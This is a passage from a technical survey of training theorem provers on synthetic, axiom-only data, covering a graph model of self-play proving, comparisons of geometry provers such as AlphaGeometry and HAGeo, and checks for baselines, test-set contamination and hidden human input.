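Which theorems a prover can learn from also depends on what it can already prove. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Thomas Chen and Zhiyuan Li represent theorems as points in a graph. Two theorems can be neighbours only if every prover of the kind being trained has similar success rates on both. In each round, a conjecturer moves from known theorems to random neighbours, the prover tries to prove them, and the next prover trains on the successes.

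Chen and Li's result that the set of provable theorems grows exponentially rests on five assumptions:

- There is a starting supply of theorems with known proofs.
- After training on enough examples, a prover has a success rate of at least p on nearly all theorems from the same source.
- Success rates on neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
- A program can list all the neighbours of any theorem.
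- The graph is infinite and well connected.

Theorems are well connected if there is a constant κ such that, for every finite set of them, the sum of the theorems' neighbour counts is at most κ times the number of links leading out of the set.

An infinite tree in which every theorem has three neighbours meets this condition. In a connected set of n theorems, the neighbour counts add up to 3n and n + 2 links lead out of the set, so κ = 3 is enough. An infinite line does not meet the condition, because the neighbour counts in a stretch of n theorems add up to 2n but only two links lead out. κ would have to be at least n, so no constant works for every stretch.

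If the prover fails to learn a share ε of its training theorems, the guaranteed minimum grows each round by a factor of

((1 − ε) / (1 − 1/(2κ²)))².

This factor is greater than 1 only if ε is below 1/(2κ²), which is about 5.6% for the tree. If ε is 1%, the factor is about 1.10, so the minimum doubles every seven or eight rounds. The number of starting examples needed can also grow exponentially, but in this case it grows by only about 1% per round.

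#### How plausible the assumptions are

The forward proposer and similar generators can easily provide the starting supply, since they produce theorems with proofs. The assumption about training is realistic at first, as Firoiu and colleagues showed with a transformer on generated problems. But the assumption must hold in every round, and a network of fixed size cannot memorise an exponentially growing set of theorems, so it would have to keep learning rules that cover the new ones.

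The limit on differences between neighbours is more doubtful. If p is 50%, neighbours' success rates can differ by at most 25 percentage points, but the success rates of INT's transformers fell by slightly more than that when the starting terms contained one extra operation. A builder could count only more similar theorems as neighbours, but this would remove links between theorems, and the growth result requires many links.

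Nobody can check two theorems against every possible prover either, so a real system would have to guess which theorems are neighbours. The graph may also consist of poorly connected clusters, which would fit the finding that Chvalovský and colleagues' networks failed to transfer from one problem collection to another.

Chen and Li acknowledge two further simplifications. Their conjecturer does not adapt to what is hard for the current prover. It also starts from one theorem at a time, so it cannot combine X → Y and Y → Z into X → Z the way a forward generator would.

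#### Measuring diversity on the graph

Exponential growth is not enough if the new theorems are padded versions of old ones. Chen and Li therefore also count the theorems within τ steps of something the prover can prove. They estimate this from the training data by starting at a random training theorem, taking τ random steps and measuring how widely the end points spread:

diversity = 1 / Σ (q(x)² / π(x)).

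Here q(x) is the probability that a walk ends at theorem x, and π(x) is the share of time that a very long random walk spends there. Suppose there are eight theorems with equal numbers of neighbours, so that π is 1/8 for each. The diversity is 0.5 if the walks end equally often at only four of them, and reaches its maximum of 1 if they end equally often at all eight.

Chen and Li's improved conjecturer chooses among neighbours to increase this number. For example, if there are four clusters of 1,000 theorems, and each theorem neighbours every other theorem in its own cluster and one theorem in each of the other clusters, a random step leaves the cluster with a probability of 3/1,002, or 0.3%. With the improved conjecturer, the probability is about 75%.

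Whether this would stop padding depends on the prover. If it proves padded theorems about as easily as the originals, they will be close to the originals in the graph and add little diversity. If extra symbols make the prover fail, as they did with INT's transformers, padded theorems will be far from the originals and the measure may favor them.

The measure also doesn't exclude cryptographic puzzles. Chen and Li illustrate their graph with the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find the exponent z for which gᶻ equals a given value. Multiplying that value by g gives a neighbouring problem whose answer is one larger, so the problems form a circle. Problems scattered around the circle would count as diverse, although they are as dull as the factoring problems.

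### Selection and transfer

The evidence on whether these rules improve transfer is mostly indirect. Firoiu and colleagues trained provers only with settings they had chosen in advance, so they could not compare them with other settings. Wernhard compared rules against human mathematics, as did Tsoukalas and colleagues, but neither trained provers. Chen and Li's work is purely theoretical.

QDTSynth's gains on miniF2F are more direct evidence that selection can help. However, its theorems came from human mathematics and the grader was a pretrained language model, so the result may not carry over to axiom-only training.

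Researchers can test a rule for selecting theorems by generating one large pool and training identical networks on equal-sized subsets of it, one chosen by the rule and one at random. They can then test the networks on the same human-written problems. Each rule needs several training runs, because a small gain in a single run could be due to chance.

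## Testing what the trained network adds in geometry

A controlled comparison can also show how much training improves a prover. Geometry, the best-known success of synthetic training, suits this comparison because the trained network only suggests auxiliary points. Researchers can measure what the network adds by keeping the deduction engine and computing budget fixed and taking the points from another source, such as random choice or hand-written rules.

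The budget can mean the number of engine runs or the total time. Suggesting a point with a network takes much longer than choosing one at random, so the network can do better than random choice when both get the same number of runs and still do worse when both get the same time. The first comparison shows whether the network has learned anything, and the second shows whether it is worth using.

When Trinh and colleagues ran this kind of test, AlphaGeometry's engine solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems with the network and 18 with human-designed heuristics. Later experiments cast doubt on how much of that lead required training.

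### Wu's method revisited

Trinh and colleagues also reported that Wu's method, an algebraic technique from 1978, solved 10 of the 30 problems. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues reran the method and reported a higher score in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024).

Wu's method writes the hypotheses and the conclusion as polynomial equations in the coordinates of the points, then divides the conclusion by the hypotheses. If the remainder is zero, the theorem holds, apart from degenerate cases. For example, if x is the midpoint of a segment from 0 to u, the hypothesis is 2x − u = 0. If the conclusion is 4x² − u² = 0, the division leaves no remainder, because 4x² − u² = (2x + u)(2x − u). The method uses no auxiliary points or training.

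Sinha and colleagues could not express four of the 30 problems in the software they used. Wu's method solved 15 of the other 26 on a laptop, 14 of them in under five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine, run together without the network, solved 21, as many as the full AlphaGeometry solved when trained on a fifth of its data. Wu's method combined with the full AlphaGeometry solved 27.

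Wu's method, an old method that involves no learning, solved seven problems that the engine could not solve alone. AlphaGeometry failed on two of those seven. The other five are nearly half of the 11 problems that AlphaGeometry solved only with its network's help.

To measure the value of the network's suggestions, a test has to get the points from another source and keep the same kind of deduction engine. A comparison with Wu's method does not do this, because Wu's method replaces the whole style of proof.

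### Random points and a simple rule

Duan and colleagues tried this in December 2025 with HAGeo, a prover that has no neural network. HAGeo first runs its engine on the problem as stated. If the engine fails, the program adds a set of auxiliary points in six rounds and runs the engine again. It repeats this with new sets of points up to 4,096 times. The engine solved 15 of the 30 problems alone and 25 with randomly chosen points.

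That equals AlphaGeometry's published score, but Duan and colleagues argue that its correct score is 24. One step in AlphaGeometry's proof of a 2020 olympiad problem requires three points to lie on a line, which the proof never establishes. The network only suggests points, so the likely cause is a bug in the engine.

The full version of HAGeo prioritises points lying on a line or circle that was not used to construct them. For example, the triangle with corners A = (1, 3), B = (0, 0) and C = (4, 0) has altitudes that meet at H = (1, 1). Reflecting H through (2, 0), the midpoint of BC, gives (3, −1). The circle through A, B and C has centre (2, 1) and radius √5. The reflected point is also √5 from the centre, so it lies on the circle and HAGeo treats it as a candidate. HAGeo applies similar tests to midpoints, intersections and feet of perpendiculars, and also includes some random constructions.

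With this rule, HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. The rule encodes human knowledge about which points tend to be useful, but it needs no training data. It also checks each point against the diagram, unlike the fixed templates that Trinh and colleagues tested.

#### Differences between the engines

HAGeo and AlphaGeometry use different engines, so the difference between their scores does not isolate the network's effect. On the 30 problems, HAGeo's engine took 1.75 seconds on average, compared with 42.77 seconds for AlphaGeometry's. HAGeo's engine also allows two names for the same point, which AlphaGeometry's does not.

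Chervonyi and colleagues added the same feature to AlphaGeometry2 and illustrate its use with an example. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the goal is to prove that X lies on a circle. It may be easier to define X′ as a point where line a meets the circle, and prove that X′ lies on b. Then X and X′ are both the intersection of a and b, so they are the same point, and X lies on the circle. An engine that requires all points to be different cannot use this argument.

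The feature helps mainly after someone has added a second copy of a point. This may be why the two engines get almost the same score on their own, 15 and 14, even though HAGeo's could be considerably stronger once a program starts adding points.

#### A larger and harder test

Thirty problems are too few to tell good provers apart, and most of these are fairly easy by olympiad standards. Duan and colleagues therefore assembled HAGeo-409, a set of 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated from 1 to 7 for difficulty. They gave AlphaGeometry roughly as many engine runs as the provers without a network, which had 2,048 attempts per problem.

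AlphaGeometry solved 177 problems, adding random points solved 204, and HAGeo's rule solved 263. Random points did better than AlphaGeometry only on problems rated below 4. On the 136 harder problems, AlphaGeometry and random points each solved 15. If the network had learned to find unusual constructions, its advantage over random points should have been greatest on hard problems, where a random choice is least likely to succeed.

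But AlphaGeometry was at a disadvantage. Each engine run had a limit of 60 seconds, and AlphaGeometry's engine averaged 43 seconds on the 30 olympiad problems, so many runs with added points may have ended early. It also kept only 16 partial solutions, instead of the 512 in its original test. Neither prover combined AlphaGeometry's network with HAGeo's engine, which would settle the question.

The comparison between random points and HAGeo's rule is cleaner because both used the same engine. Raising random attempts from 2,048 to 8,192 solved 14 more problems, while using the rule at 2,048 attempts solved 59 more. The choice of points matters, but the experiment does not show that synthetic training is a good way to learn which points to add.

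### Systems that kept synthetic training

Four later systems retained a trained network. AlphaGeometry2 and GenesisGeo extend the pipeline of random diagrams described earlier. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search*, introduced TongGeometry, which generated far more problems than any of the others. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid-Omni*, used far fewer. The scores below are for the same 30 olympiad problems:

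| System | Synthetic problems | Starting network | Engine alone | Engine with other suggestions | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million, of which 9 million have constructions | Random weights | 14 | 18 (human heuristics) | 25 |
| HAGeo | None | No network | 15 | 25 (random points) | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry2 | About 300 million, of which half have constructions | Some random, some pretrained | 15 | Not reported | 30 |
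| TongGeometry | 6.7 billion, all with constructions | Pretrained | 18 | Not reported | 30 |
| GenesisGeo | 1 million, all with constructions | Pretrained | 16 | 26 (HAGeo's rule) | 29 |
| Euclid-Omni | 100,000, all with constructions | Pretrained | 16 | 17 (GPT-4o) | 22 |

The amount of synthetic data does not predict the gain over the engine. GenesisGeo solves 13 more problems than the engine with a million examples, while TongGeometry solves 12 more with 6.7 billion. Two of the systems solve every problem, so this test can no longer show whether more data would help them.

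#### AlphaGeometry2

Chervonyi and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry2 on all the geometry problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, which they translated into 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 and the original AlphaGeometry solved 27.

Much of this gain came from a richer language. The new version can describe moving points and linear equations between lengths or angles, which raised the number of problems it can express from 33 (66%) to 44 (88%). AlphaGeometry failed on only six of the 33 problems it could express, so at least nine of the 15 additional solutions are to problems the old language could not describe.

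The new engine is also more than 300 times faster. The network is larger and receives a list of facts the engine has already proved. The system solved 42 problems with several searches running in parallel and sharing their results, and 38 with a single search.

The best evidence about training comes from testing one network at different stages. The engine alone solved 16 problems. With the network after 250 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, it solved 27, as many as the fully trained AlphaGeometry. After the network was trained further, they solved 38. The engine and the search stayed the same, so the 11 additional problems are due to the extra training on synthetic problems.

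The initial gain of 11 problems, from 16 to 27 solved, is harder to interpret. Random points might have produced a similar gain, as they did in HAGeo, but Chervonyi and colleagues do not report that baseline. The curve also tracks how long the network trained, so it does not show how many different theorems the network needed.

Another experiment tested whether training first on human mathematical text improves on axiom-only training. A network of 3.3 billion parameters trained from scratch solved about as many problems as one that had first trained on such text. The two networks suggested somewhat different points, so together they solved more problems than either did alone.

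#### TongGeometry

The strength of TongGeometry's engine makes it harder to judge what its network adds. On a second set of 225 olympiad problems, the engine alone solved 101, while AlphaGeometry with its network solved 102. On this set, better deduction rules made up for nearly everything that AlphaGeometry's training added.

TongGeometry's networks then raised the number of problems solved from 101 to 183. One network suggests constructions, and the other estimates how many steps remain. Without the second network, the system still solved 177, so nearly all of the gain came with the first. AlphaGeometry's network had added only 28 problems to the 74 its engine solved alone.

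Zhang and colleagues report no test with random points or smaller amounts of data, so it is unclear how much of this gain of 82 problems came from the synthetic data. The networks were also fine-tuned language models rather than trained from scratch. Statistics from 196 human olympiad problems guided the generator, and the 225 test problems came from the same collection. TongGeometry is therefore weak evidence for training on axioms alone, even though none of the test problems appeared in its training data.

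#### GenesisGeo

GenesisGeo comes closest to the test described at the start of this section. Zhu and colleagues ran their engine with points from their version of HAGeo's rule, then with points from a trained network. They tested both on the 30 olympiad problems, the 95 olympiad problems in IMO-95, and HAGeo-409 without five problems that AlphaGeometry cannot express.

With 8,192 attempts per problem, the rule solved 26, 59 and 270 problems on the three sets. A network trained only on text solved 28, 59 and 270. Training on a million synthetic problems therefore led to two more solved problems on the smallest set and none on the two larger ones. A version that also took diagrams as input solved 29, 63 and 278.

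Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the budgets were not equal. The rule added points over six rounds in each attempt, while the network added points one at a time to a depth of four. But the network's search was large, with up to 16,384 suggestions in a full round, and each method had an hour per problem. The result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a trained network is essential at this level.

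Changing the engine had a bigger effect. Zhu and colleagues used the same rule and the same number of attempts with three engines. On HAGeo-409, AlphaGeometry2's engine solved 231 problems, the open-source engine Newclid solved 249, and their own solved 270. The 39-problem gap between the weakest and strongest engines is almost five times the gain from their best network.

The experiments also varied the training, but every version used synthetic problems. A network that had completed only the first training stage, which taught it to reproduce whole solutions, solved 52 of the IMO-95 problems, fewer than the 56 that the rule solved with its smallest budget. The experiments did not test the pretrained network without any geometry training, so it is unknown how much of the final score came from the pretraining.

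Reruns of the same system can produce very different scores. AlphaGeometry solved 177 problems from HAGeo-409 when Duan and colleagues ran it, but 112 when Zhu and colleagues ran it on a version with five fewer problems. The two teams used different search settings and time limits. The difference in scores is larger than most of the gains in dispute, so a new prover's lead over a rerun of AlphaGeometry is weak evidence of better training.

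#### Euclid-Omni

Li and colleagues compared their trained network with general-purpose language models, pairing each with the same engine. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received a description of the engine's language, each solved 17 of the 30 problems, one more than the engine alone. The network trained on 100,000 synthetic problems solved 22. On the 231 easier problems that Trinh and colleagues also used, the engine alone solved 207, each general-purpose model 213 and the trained network 223.

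This agrees with the earlier result for GPT-4 with AlphaGeometry's engine. However, the trained network started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and Li and colleagues do not report that model's score without the geometry training. Part of the trained network's lead over GPT-4o could therefore predate the geometry training.

The paper describes the system as competitive with AlphaGeometry despite using a thousandth of the training data. This overstates the reduction in data, because only 9 million of AlphaGeometry's 100 million examples had constructions and Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already learned from a large amount of human mathematics. The system's score of 22 is also below the 25 that HAGeo's engine achieved with random points, even though that engine was no stronger on its own than the system's engine.

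### How much to credit to synthetic data

Synthetic problems teach a network to suggest useful points. The strongest evidence is the rise from 27 to 38 problems solved during AlphaGeometry2's training. Euclid-Omni's lead over general-purpose models also supports this. AlphaGeometry's lower score when trained on a fifth of its data is weaker evidence, because the difference was only four problems.

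The published results do not show that this skill is needed to score in the mid-to-high twenties on the 30 olympiad problems. With a fast engine, adding random points solved 25 and choosing points by a simple rule solved 28. Papers that compare only the engine alone with the full system attribute to the network every problem that almost any added points would make solvable. In HAGeo, random points closed 10 problems of the 13-problem gap between the engine alone and the best version.

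A trained network may still need far fewer attempts than random search. With 32 suggestions per problem and no further search, AlphaGeometry2's network solved 9 of 26 problems that required constructions. HAGeo's random search, with up to 4,096 attempts per problem, solved 10 more problems than its engine alone. These figures come from different engines and problem sets, so they only suggest an advantage. If the advantage is real, it should matter most for problems that need several unusual points, because each point multiplies the number of possible combinations.

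AlphaGeometry2 and TongGeometry, the two systems with the highest scores, have no random-point baseline. Synthetic training may therefore account for most of their success on the hardest problems, or a better engine and a large search might get nearly as far without it. Their engines also generated their training data, so a faster engine improved both the search and the data. Comparing the finished systems doesn't show how much each improvement contributed.

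One experiment could resolve much of this by using a single engine on the harder half of HAGeo-409 to compare random points, HAGeo's rule, an untrained base model, and networks trained from scratch on, say, 100,000, 1 million and 10 million synthetic problems. Each would get the same number of engine runs in one trial and the same total time in another. The differences between the three trained networks would show the effect of the data, and their lead over HAGeo's rule would show whether generating it was worthwhile.

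## Checking the baseline, the test set and hidden human input

In geometry, researchers can replace the network and leave the deduction engine alone, which makes its contribution fairly easy to measure. Other provers are harder to take apart, but the same kind of checking applies. Anyone judging a claim that a prover learned from axioms alone and transfers to human problems can work through six steps:

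1. Run the same search without learning, on the same hardware and with the same time limit, and subtract its score.
2. Train the same network on human proofs and on an equal number of generated ones.
3. Count the human problems that dropped out before testing began, and find out why.
4. Look for the test problems in the training data.
5. List everything people supplied besides the axioms, including the settings and how they chose them.
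6. Rename the symbols, start from random weights and change the axioms, and see whether the result survives.

### Subtracting the score without learning

The forward proposer's first test makes a good worked example, because Aygün and colleagues published the basic prover's score for every axiom set. For their small network, the calculation is:

- Headline score: 326 / 606 = 53.8%
- Same search, with clause size as the only guide: 255 / 606 = 42.1%
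- Gain from training: 71 / 606 = 11.7 percentage points

The basic prover achieved more than three quarters of the headline score without any training. The gain of 71 is a net figure. The trained prover solved 77 problems that the basic prover missed, but failed on 6 that the basic prover solved. With the graph network, the prover gained 53 problems and lost 12. Counting only the new proofs would overstate the improvement in both cases.

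The baseline has to run on the same hardware as the trained prover. The original Holophrasm prover solved 388 Metamath theorems in 2016, and Wang and Deng's best version, trained with theorems generated by MetaGen, solved 600. Comparing those two results would have credited MetaGen with all 212 additional theorems. Wang and Deng reimplemented Holophrasm to run on graphics processors and trained it on the same human proofs. This baseline solved 557 theorems, an improvement they attributed to its greater speed. The generated theorems therefore accounted for 43 of the 212.

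Some papers count every problem a prover solves at any point during training. The right baseline for such a score is an untrained prover that makes as many attempts, like the control Polu and colleagues ran for their generated inequalities.

The natural baseline for Minimo is the network saved before the first round of training, when its policy is close to uniform. Poesia and colleagues gave every version of the network up to 2,000 search expansions per human-written theorem. The baseline matters because some of these theorems take almost no skill to prove, such as (x · y) + z = (x · y) + z in arithmetic and "A implies A" in logic.

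The comparison with human data should use equal amounts of human and generated data, which neither Aygün and colleagues nor Wang and Deng tried. A builder with 200 human proofs could train one network on those, a second on 200 generated proofs and a third on 200,000 generated proofs. Comparing the first two would show whether generated proofs train a network as well as the same number of human proofs, and the third would show whether quantity makes up for any difference. All three should train for the same number of steps.

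### Problems that never reached the test

AlphaGeometry's score of 25 out of 30 covers only problems that its language can express. Trinh and colleagues could translate 75% of the non-combinatorial geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiads since 2000, and geometric inequalities were among those left out. The full set therefore had about 40 problems, and AlphaGeometry solved about 63% of them if the untranslatable ones count as failures.

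Both percentages are legitimate. The 83% on translated problems is the better measure of how well the program proves problems it can read, while the 63% is closer to what someone would want to know before relying on it for olympiad geometry.

Minimo's test set left out theorems that build on others, because Minimo starts every proof from the axioms. Poesia and colleagues kept 10 levels of the Natural Number Game that are about numbers and whose proofs need no earlier lemmas. These levels are a sensible test of whether the network learned anything, but they don't measure how well it proves theorems that depend on a growing library, as the game and most of mathematics do. *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers* (Li, 2026) took 68 problems from a newer version of the game and supplied the previously proved theorems with each one.

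Aygün and colleagues excluded axiom sets that had more than 1,000 clauses, had fewer than ten human theorems or needed equality. The size limit probably helped their prover, which could not pick out the relevant axioms from a large collection. Readers can allow for such choices if a paper gives the number of candidate problems, the number tested and the number solved.

### Test problems in the training data

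A generator can produce a test problem by chance. This weakens the claim of transfer, since the network may have memorised the proof. It doesn't affect the claim that training used only axioms, because no person supplied the problem.

Trinh and colleagues rewrote their generated theorems in a standard form and compared them with two human-made collections. The generated theorems included none of the 30 olympiad problems, but they did include nearly 20 problems from an older collection of mostly moderate problems and well-known theorems. The second test also came from this older collection, and AlphaGeometry solved 228 of its 231 problems.

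The duplicates hardly affect the overall score. If AlphaGeometry solved 20 of them, removing those 20 would leave 208 out of 211, still 98.6%. But AlphaGeometry solved only 15 more problems on this test than the engine with human heuristics, so the whole lead could come from theorems in its training data. That is unlikely, because the engine can probably prove many of the well-known theorems without the network. Separate scores for the duplicates and the rest would show how much of the lead comes from the duplicates.

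Comparing theorems in a standard form also misses some near-duplicates. It would probably miss a generated theorem that is a test problem with one unnecessary premise removed or a point constructed differently. A stricter check would give the engine one theorem and test whether the other follows in a step or two.

Exact duplicates are easy to prevent when the supply of problems is unlimited. Wu and colleagues fixed INT's test problems first, then made sure that the training problems they generated were different.

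### What people supplied

Axiom-only training still leaves a lot of room for human knowledge, as a comparison of the five main systems shows:

| System | Axioms and rules | Guidance for the generator | Human theorems or proofs | Names the network reads | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT | 18 algebra axioms | Hand-written rules for each axiom, starting statements, axiom orders | None | Letters and arithmetic signs | Chosen on generated problems |
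| Forward proposer (2020) | Ten TPTP axiom sets, resolution | Ten random steps | None | None | Two chosen on part of a test domain |
| MetaGen | 1,099 axioms of set.mm, substitution | Rules for matching and joining proofs | Statements always, proofs in some versions | Metamath symbols | Human theorems available for validation |
| AlphaGeometry | Geometric and algebraic rules | Menu of constructions | None | Points and geometric relations | Mostly software defaults |
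| Minimo | Axioms for three fields | Type rules, difficulty thresholds | None | Names such as "nat", letter by letter | Search limits, training length |

MetaGen is the only one of the five that used human theorems, but the other four also received more than a bare list of axioms. AlphaGeometry's set of constructions includes composite ones such as the centroid and the excentre. The definition of the centroid relies on the theorem that a triangle's three medians meet at one point. The generator therefore starts with concepts that people singled out after studying a lot of geometry. To measure the effect of the composite constructions, a builder could delete them, generate new data and retrain the network.

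The test problems also influenced AlphaGeometry's construction language. Trinh and colleagues chose a simple one that could describe the 30 olympiad problems and worked well with the engine. The generator therefore drew its diagrams in a language that suited the test, although no test problem or solution entered the training data this way.

Minimo's axiom files contain hints about how to use the axioms. For example, Poesia and colleagues marked the induction axiom for backward reasoning and the rules of addition for forward reasoning. A bare axiom system does not include such hints, although they are far less informative than a proof.

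#### Settings chosen on test problems

Aygün and colleagues used part of the geometry set GEO8 to tune M, the constant that scales clause size in their cost function. They also used GEO8 theorems to choose how many rounds of processing the graph network performs. GEO8 then counted towards the final score.

Their published results are detailed enough to check whether this matters. GEO8 seems to share many theorems with GEO6, so the safest check removes both:

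| Test problems | Basic prover | Small network | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 606 | 255 (42.1%) | 326 (53.8%) | 11.7 points |
| 350 without GEO6 and GEO8 | 99 (28.3%) | 143 (40.9%) | 12.6 points |

The gain is slightly larger without the two sets, so tuning on GEO8 does not explain it. The human problems still influenced the value of M used everywhere else. The team could have avoided this by choosing M on held-out generated theorems, as it did when selecting its networks.

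### Renaming the symbols

Names in the axioms can bring in human knowledge. If an axiom contains "add" or "succ" (for successor), a language model can use facts about arithmetic that it never derived. Replacing the names with random strings removes this help and leaves the logic unchanged.

A network trained from scratch needs a different version of the test. If its training data always used the name "add", replacing that name with a random string will disrupt its output even though it has learned no human mathematics. The builder should therefore rename the symbols in the axioms, generate new theorems and train a new network. The new network's score should match the old one's, apart from normal variation between runs. The two networks of Aygün and colleagues don't need this test because the small one receives only counts and the graph network's input stays the same when the names change.

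Recent studies have applied renaming and similar tests to provers and general-purpose models trained on human text. They show how much familiar wording can affect results, but none of them tested an axiom-only system.

Li renamed the definitions, operators, axioms and theorems in the 68 Natural Number Game problems. There were six versions, from the original names to fully random ones, and each model tried every problem five times per version. A statistical test then estimated how often chance alone would produce differences between versions as large as the ones observed:

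| Model | Probability by chance |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.01% |
| GPT-4o | 2.4% |
| GPT-5 | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 30.8% |

When the names changed, the success rates of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o dropped significantly by the usual 5% standard. Li concludes that the other three, all reasoning models, kept the same accuracy. The evidence for that is weaker, because a test with five runs per version can easily miss a small drop, and GPT-5's result was close to the threshold. All five models took significantly longer to answer with the changed names.

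Renaming the symbols also doesn't hide the structure of the axioms, so a model may still recognise arithmetic from the form of its rules. Li found no model that explicitly translated the strings back into familiar terms, but a model could do this without writing it down.

Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026), in *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, changed the form of the statements as well as the names. They wrote 5 to 15 new versions of each miniF2F problem, for example by swapping the two sides of an equation, and renamed the variables and hypotheses in some of them. Lean proofs confirmed that each version was equivalent to the original. These are the scores of several open-source provers with eight attempts per problem:

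| Prover | Validation, original | Validation, rewritten | Test, original | Test, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 57.7% | 51.6% | 51.7% | 47.4% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 78.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% | 59.7% |
| The same, with written reasoning | 78.1% | 75.9% | 71.0% | 68.5% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, with written reasoning | 81.1% | 79.5% | 74.6% | 72.9% |

Every prover did worse on the rewritten problems, by between 1.6 and 7.3 points. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's score fell much more on the validation problems than on the test problems. Olejniczak and colleagues take this as a sign that its developers selected a model that suited the wording of the validation set. Comparing the two drops would then be a useful way to detect overfitting, but the evidence is mixed, because the drops were almost equal when the same model wrote out its reasoning.

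The drops are averages, and the success rate on a single problem can change far more. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 failed all 64 attempts at the original version of some problems but solved a rewritten version every time. A low score on one wording is therefore poor evidence that a prover can't do the mathematics. Spreading 64 attempts over eight versions of each problem also raised DeepSeek-Prover-V2's test score from 66.8% to 68.8%.

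### Starting from random weights

A pretrained network's success may come from human-written text rather than the generated theorems. The smaller GPT-f model, for example, gained far more from pretraining than from synthetic proofs.

To exclude the human input that comes with pretraining, a builder can train the same network from random weights on the same generated data. AlphaGeometry, Minimo and the forward proposer's networks all started from random weights, and AlphaGeometry2 did about as well from scratch as with pretraining. If training from scratch costs too much, a builder can test the pretrained network without training it on the generated theorems. The difference between its results with and without that training shows what the theorems added, although the complete system still isn't an example of axiom-only training.

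### Unfamiliar definitions and axioms

A prover may also depend on familiar definitions. *TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 exercises from the Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. That version builds many concepts from scratch instead of taking them from mathlib. The team translated each exercise into mathlib's definitions, so every problem had two versions. The comparison depends on the two versions being equivalent, and human experts had to correct 33 of the automatic translations.

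| Model | Attempts | Mathlib version | Tao's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 72.7% | 49.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 70.7% | 37.3% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 69.3% | 41.3% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 50.0% | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 70.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 64.7% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 60.7% | 46.0% |

The specialised provers lost about 26 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model, lost 13 points and outscored every specialised prover on Tao's version, with far fewer attempts.

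The drop depended on how many of Tao's own definitions an exercise used. On the 35 exercises that used none, the specialised provers averaged 68.1% on the mathlib version and 67.1% on Tao's. On the 34 that used ten or more, they averaged 53.4% on the mathlib version and 6.4% on Tao's.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that the provers have trouble with unfamiliar definitions and that the mathematics is no harder. However, Tao's version can also require longer proofs. In one exercise, the natural numbers are a new type and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a, so the prover has to establish basic facts about order that mathlib already contains. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none. The extra work therefore probably accounts for some of the 26-point drop. Supplying the missing lemmas in Tao's notation would separate its effect from that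 of the unfamiliar definitions.

The team also deleted the definitions from the prompt. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B still solved 30% of the exercises, compared with 49.3% with the definitions included. Many of these needed no special definitions or used ones close to mathlib's, and some proofs used mathlib's versions, which defeated the point of the exercise. This test for hidden knowledge is easy to run, and it works because a prover that solves a problem without the definitions it needs must have learned them elsewhere.

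Every axiom system is new to a network that starts from random weights, so changing the axioms tests the designers' choices more than the network. If a generator works only with the axioms its designers had in mind, its code and settings probably contain knowledge about that field. Aygün and colleagues came close to running such a test, since they used one generator and one value of M for all ten axiom sets. The small network improved on the basic prover in eight of them.

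In a stricter version, the team would freeze the code and settings, and then someone outside the team would choose the axioms. Li recommends testing language models on entirely new, non-standard axiom systems, which would also suit this purpose. These systems have no library of human theorems, so someone would also have to write the test problems, preferably without seeing the generator's output.

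## Diagnosing failure on human-written problems

If a fair test shows that a prover does badly on human-written problems, the builder has to find out why, because each cause needs a different repair. Five causes account for most of the failures described so far:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Near-perfect scores on generated problems, much lower ones on human problems | The generator has nothing left to teach | Count the generated problems that the prover solves only some of the time |
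| A whole class of human problems unsolved | The generator cannot produce theorems of that form | Compare the form of each human problem with the generator's output |
| Only theorems with short proofs solved | No lemmas | Supply the lemmas from a known proof |
| Scores fall as the library grows | Poor choice of premises | Supply only the premises that a known proof uses |
| Progress in some fields but none in another | No symbolic engine for that field | See how far existing software gets on easy problems there |

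### A generator with nothing left to teach

Firoiu and colleagues' transformer already solved nearly all the generated problems in most domains, so they concluded that it had little left to learn from the forward proposer. Yet their best trained prover still failed on more than a quarter of the human-written problems. Lample and colleagues' network similarly solved every generated problem but no more than 36% of textbook identities.

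Such a gap could also mean that the human problems are harder. Results from a second prover, E, help separate the two explanations. E solved fewer generated problems than the transformer but more human-written ones. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the same prover would probably have solved more problems in both sets. The reversal suggests that part of the transformer's skill was specific to the proposer's theorems, although the team had also chosen the proposer's settings to make its theorems hard for E.

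Two recent Lean provers filter training problems by success rate, and the same filter can show when a problem generator is exhausted. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2025) restricts reinforcement learning to problems that the current model solves at least once but in no more than 75% of its attempts. *Pythagoras-Prover* keeps a problem if between one and five of eight attempts succeed. A problem that the prover solves half the time passes this second filter 85% of the time, while one that it solves 99% of the time passes about once in 18,500 tries. If almost none of the generator's problems pass, the prover will learn very little from more of the same data.

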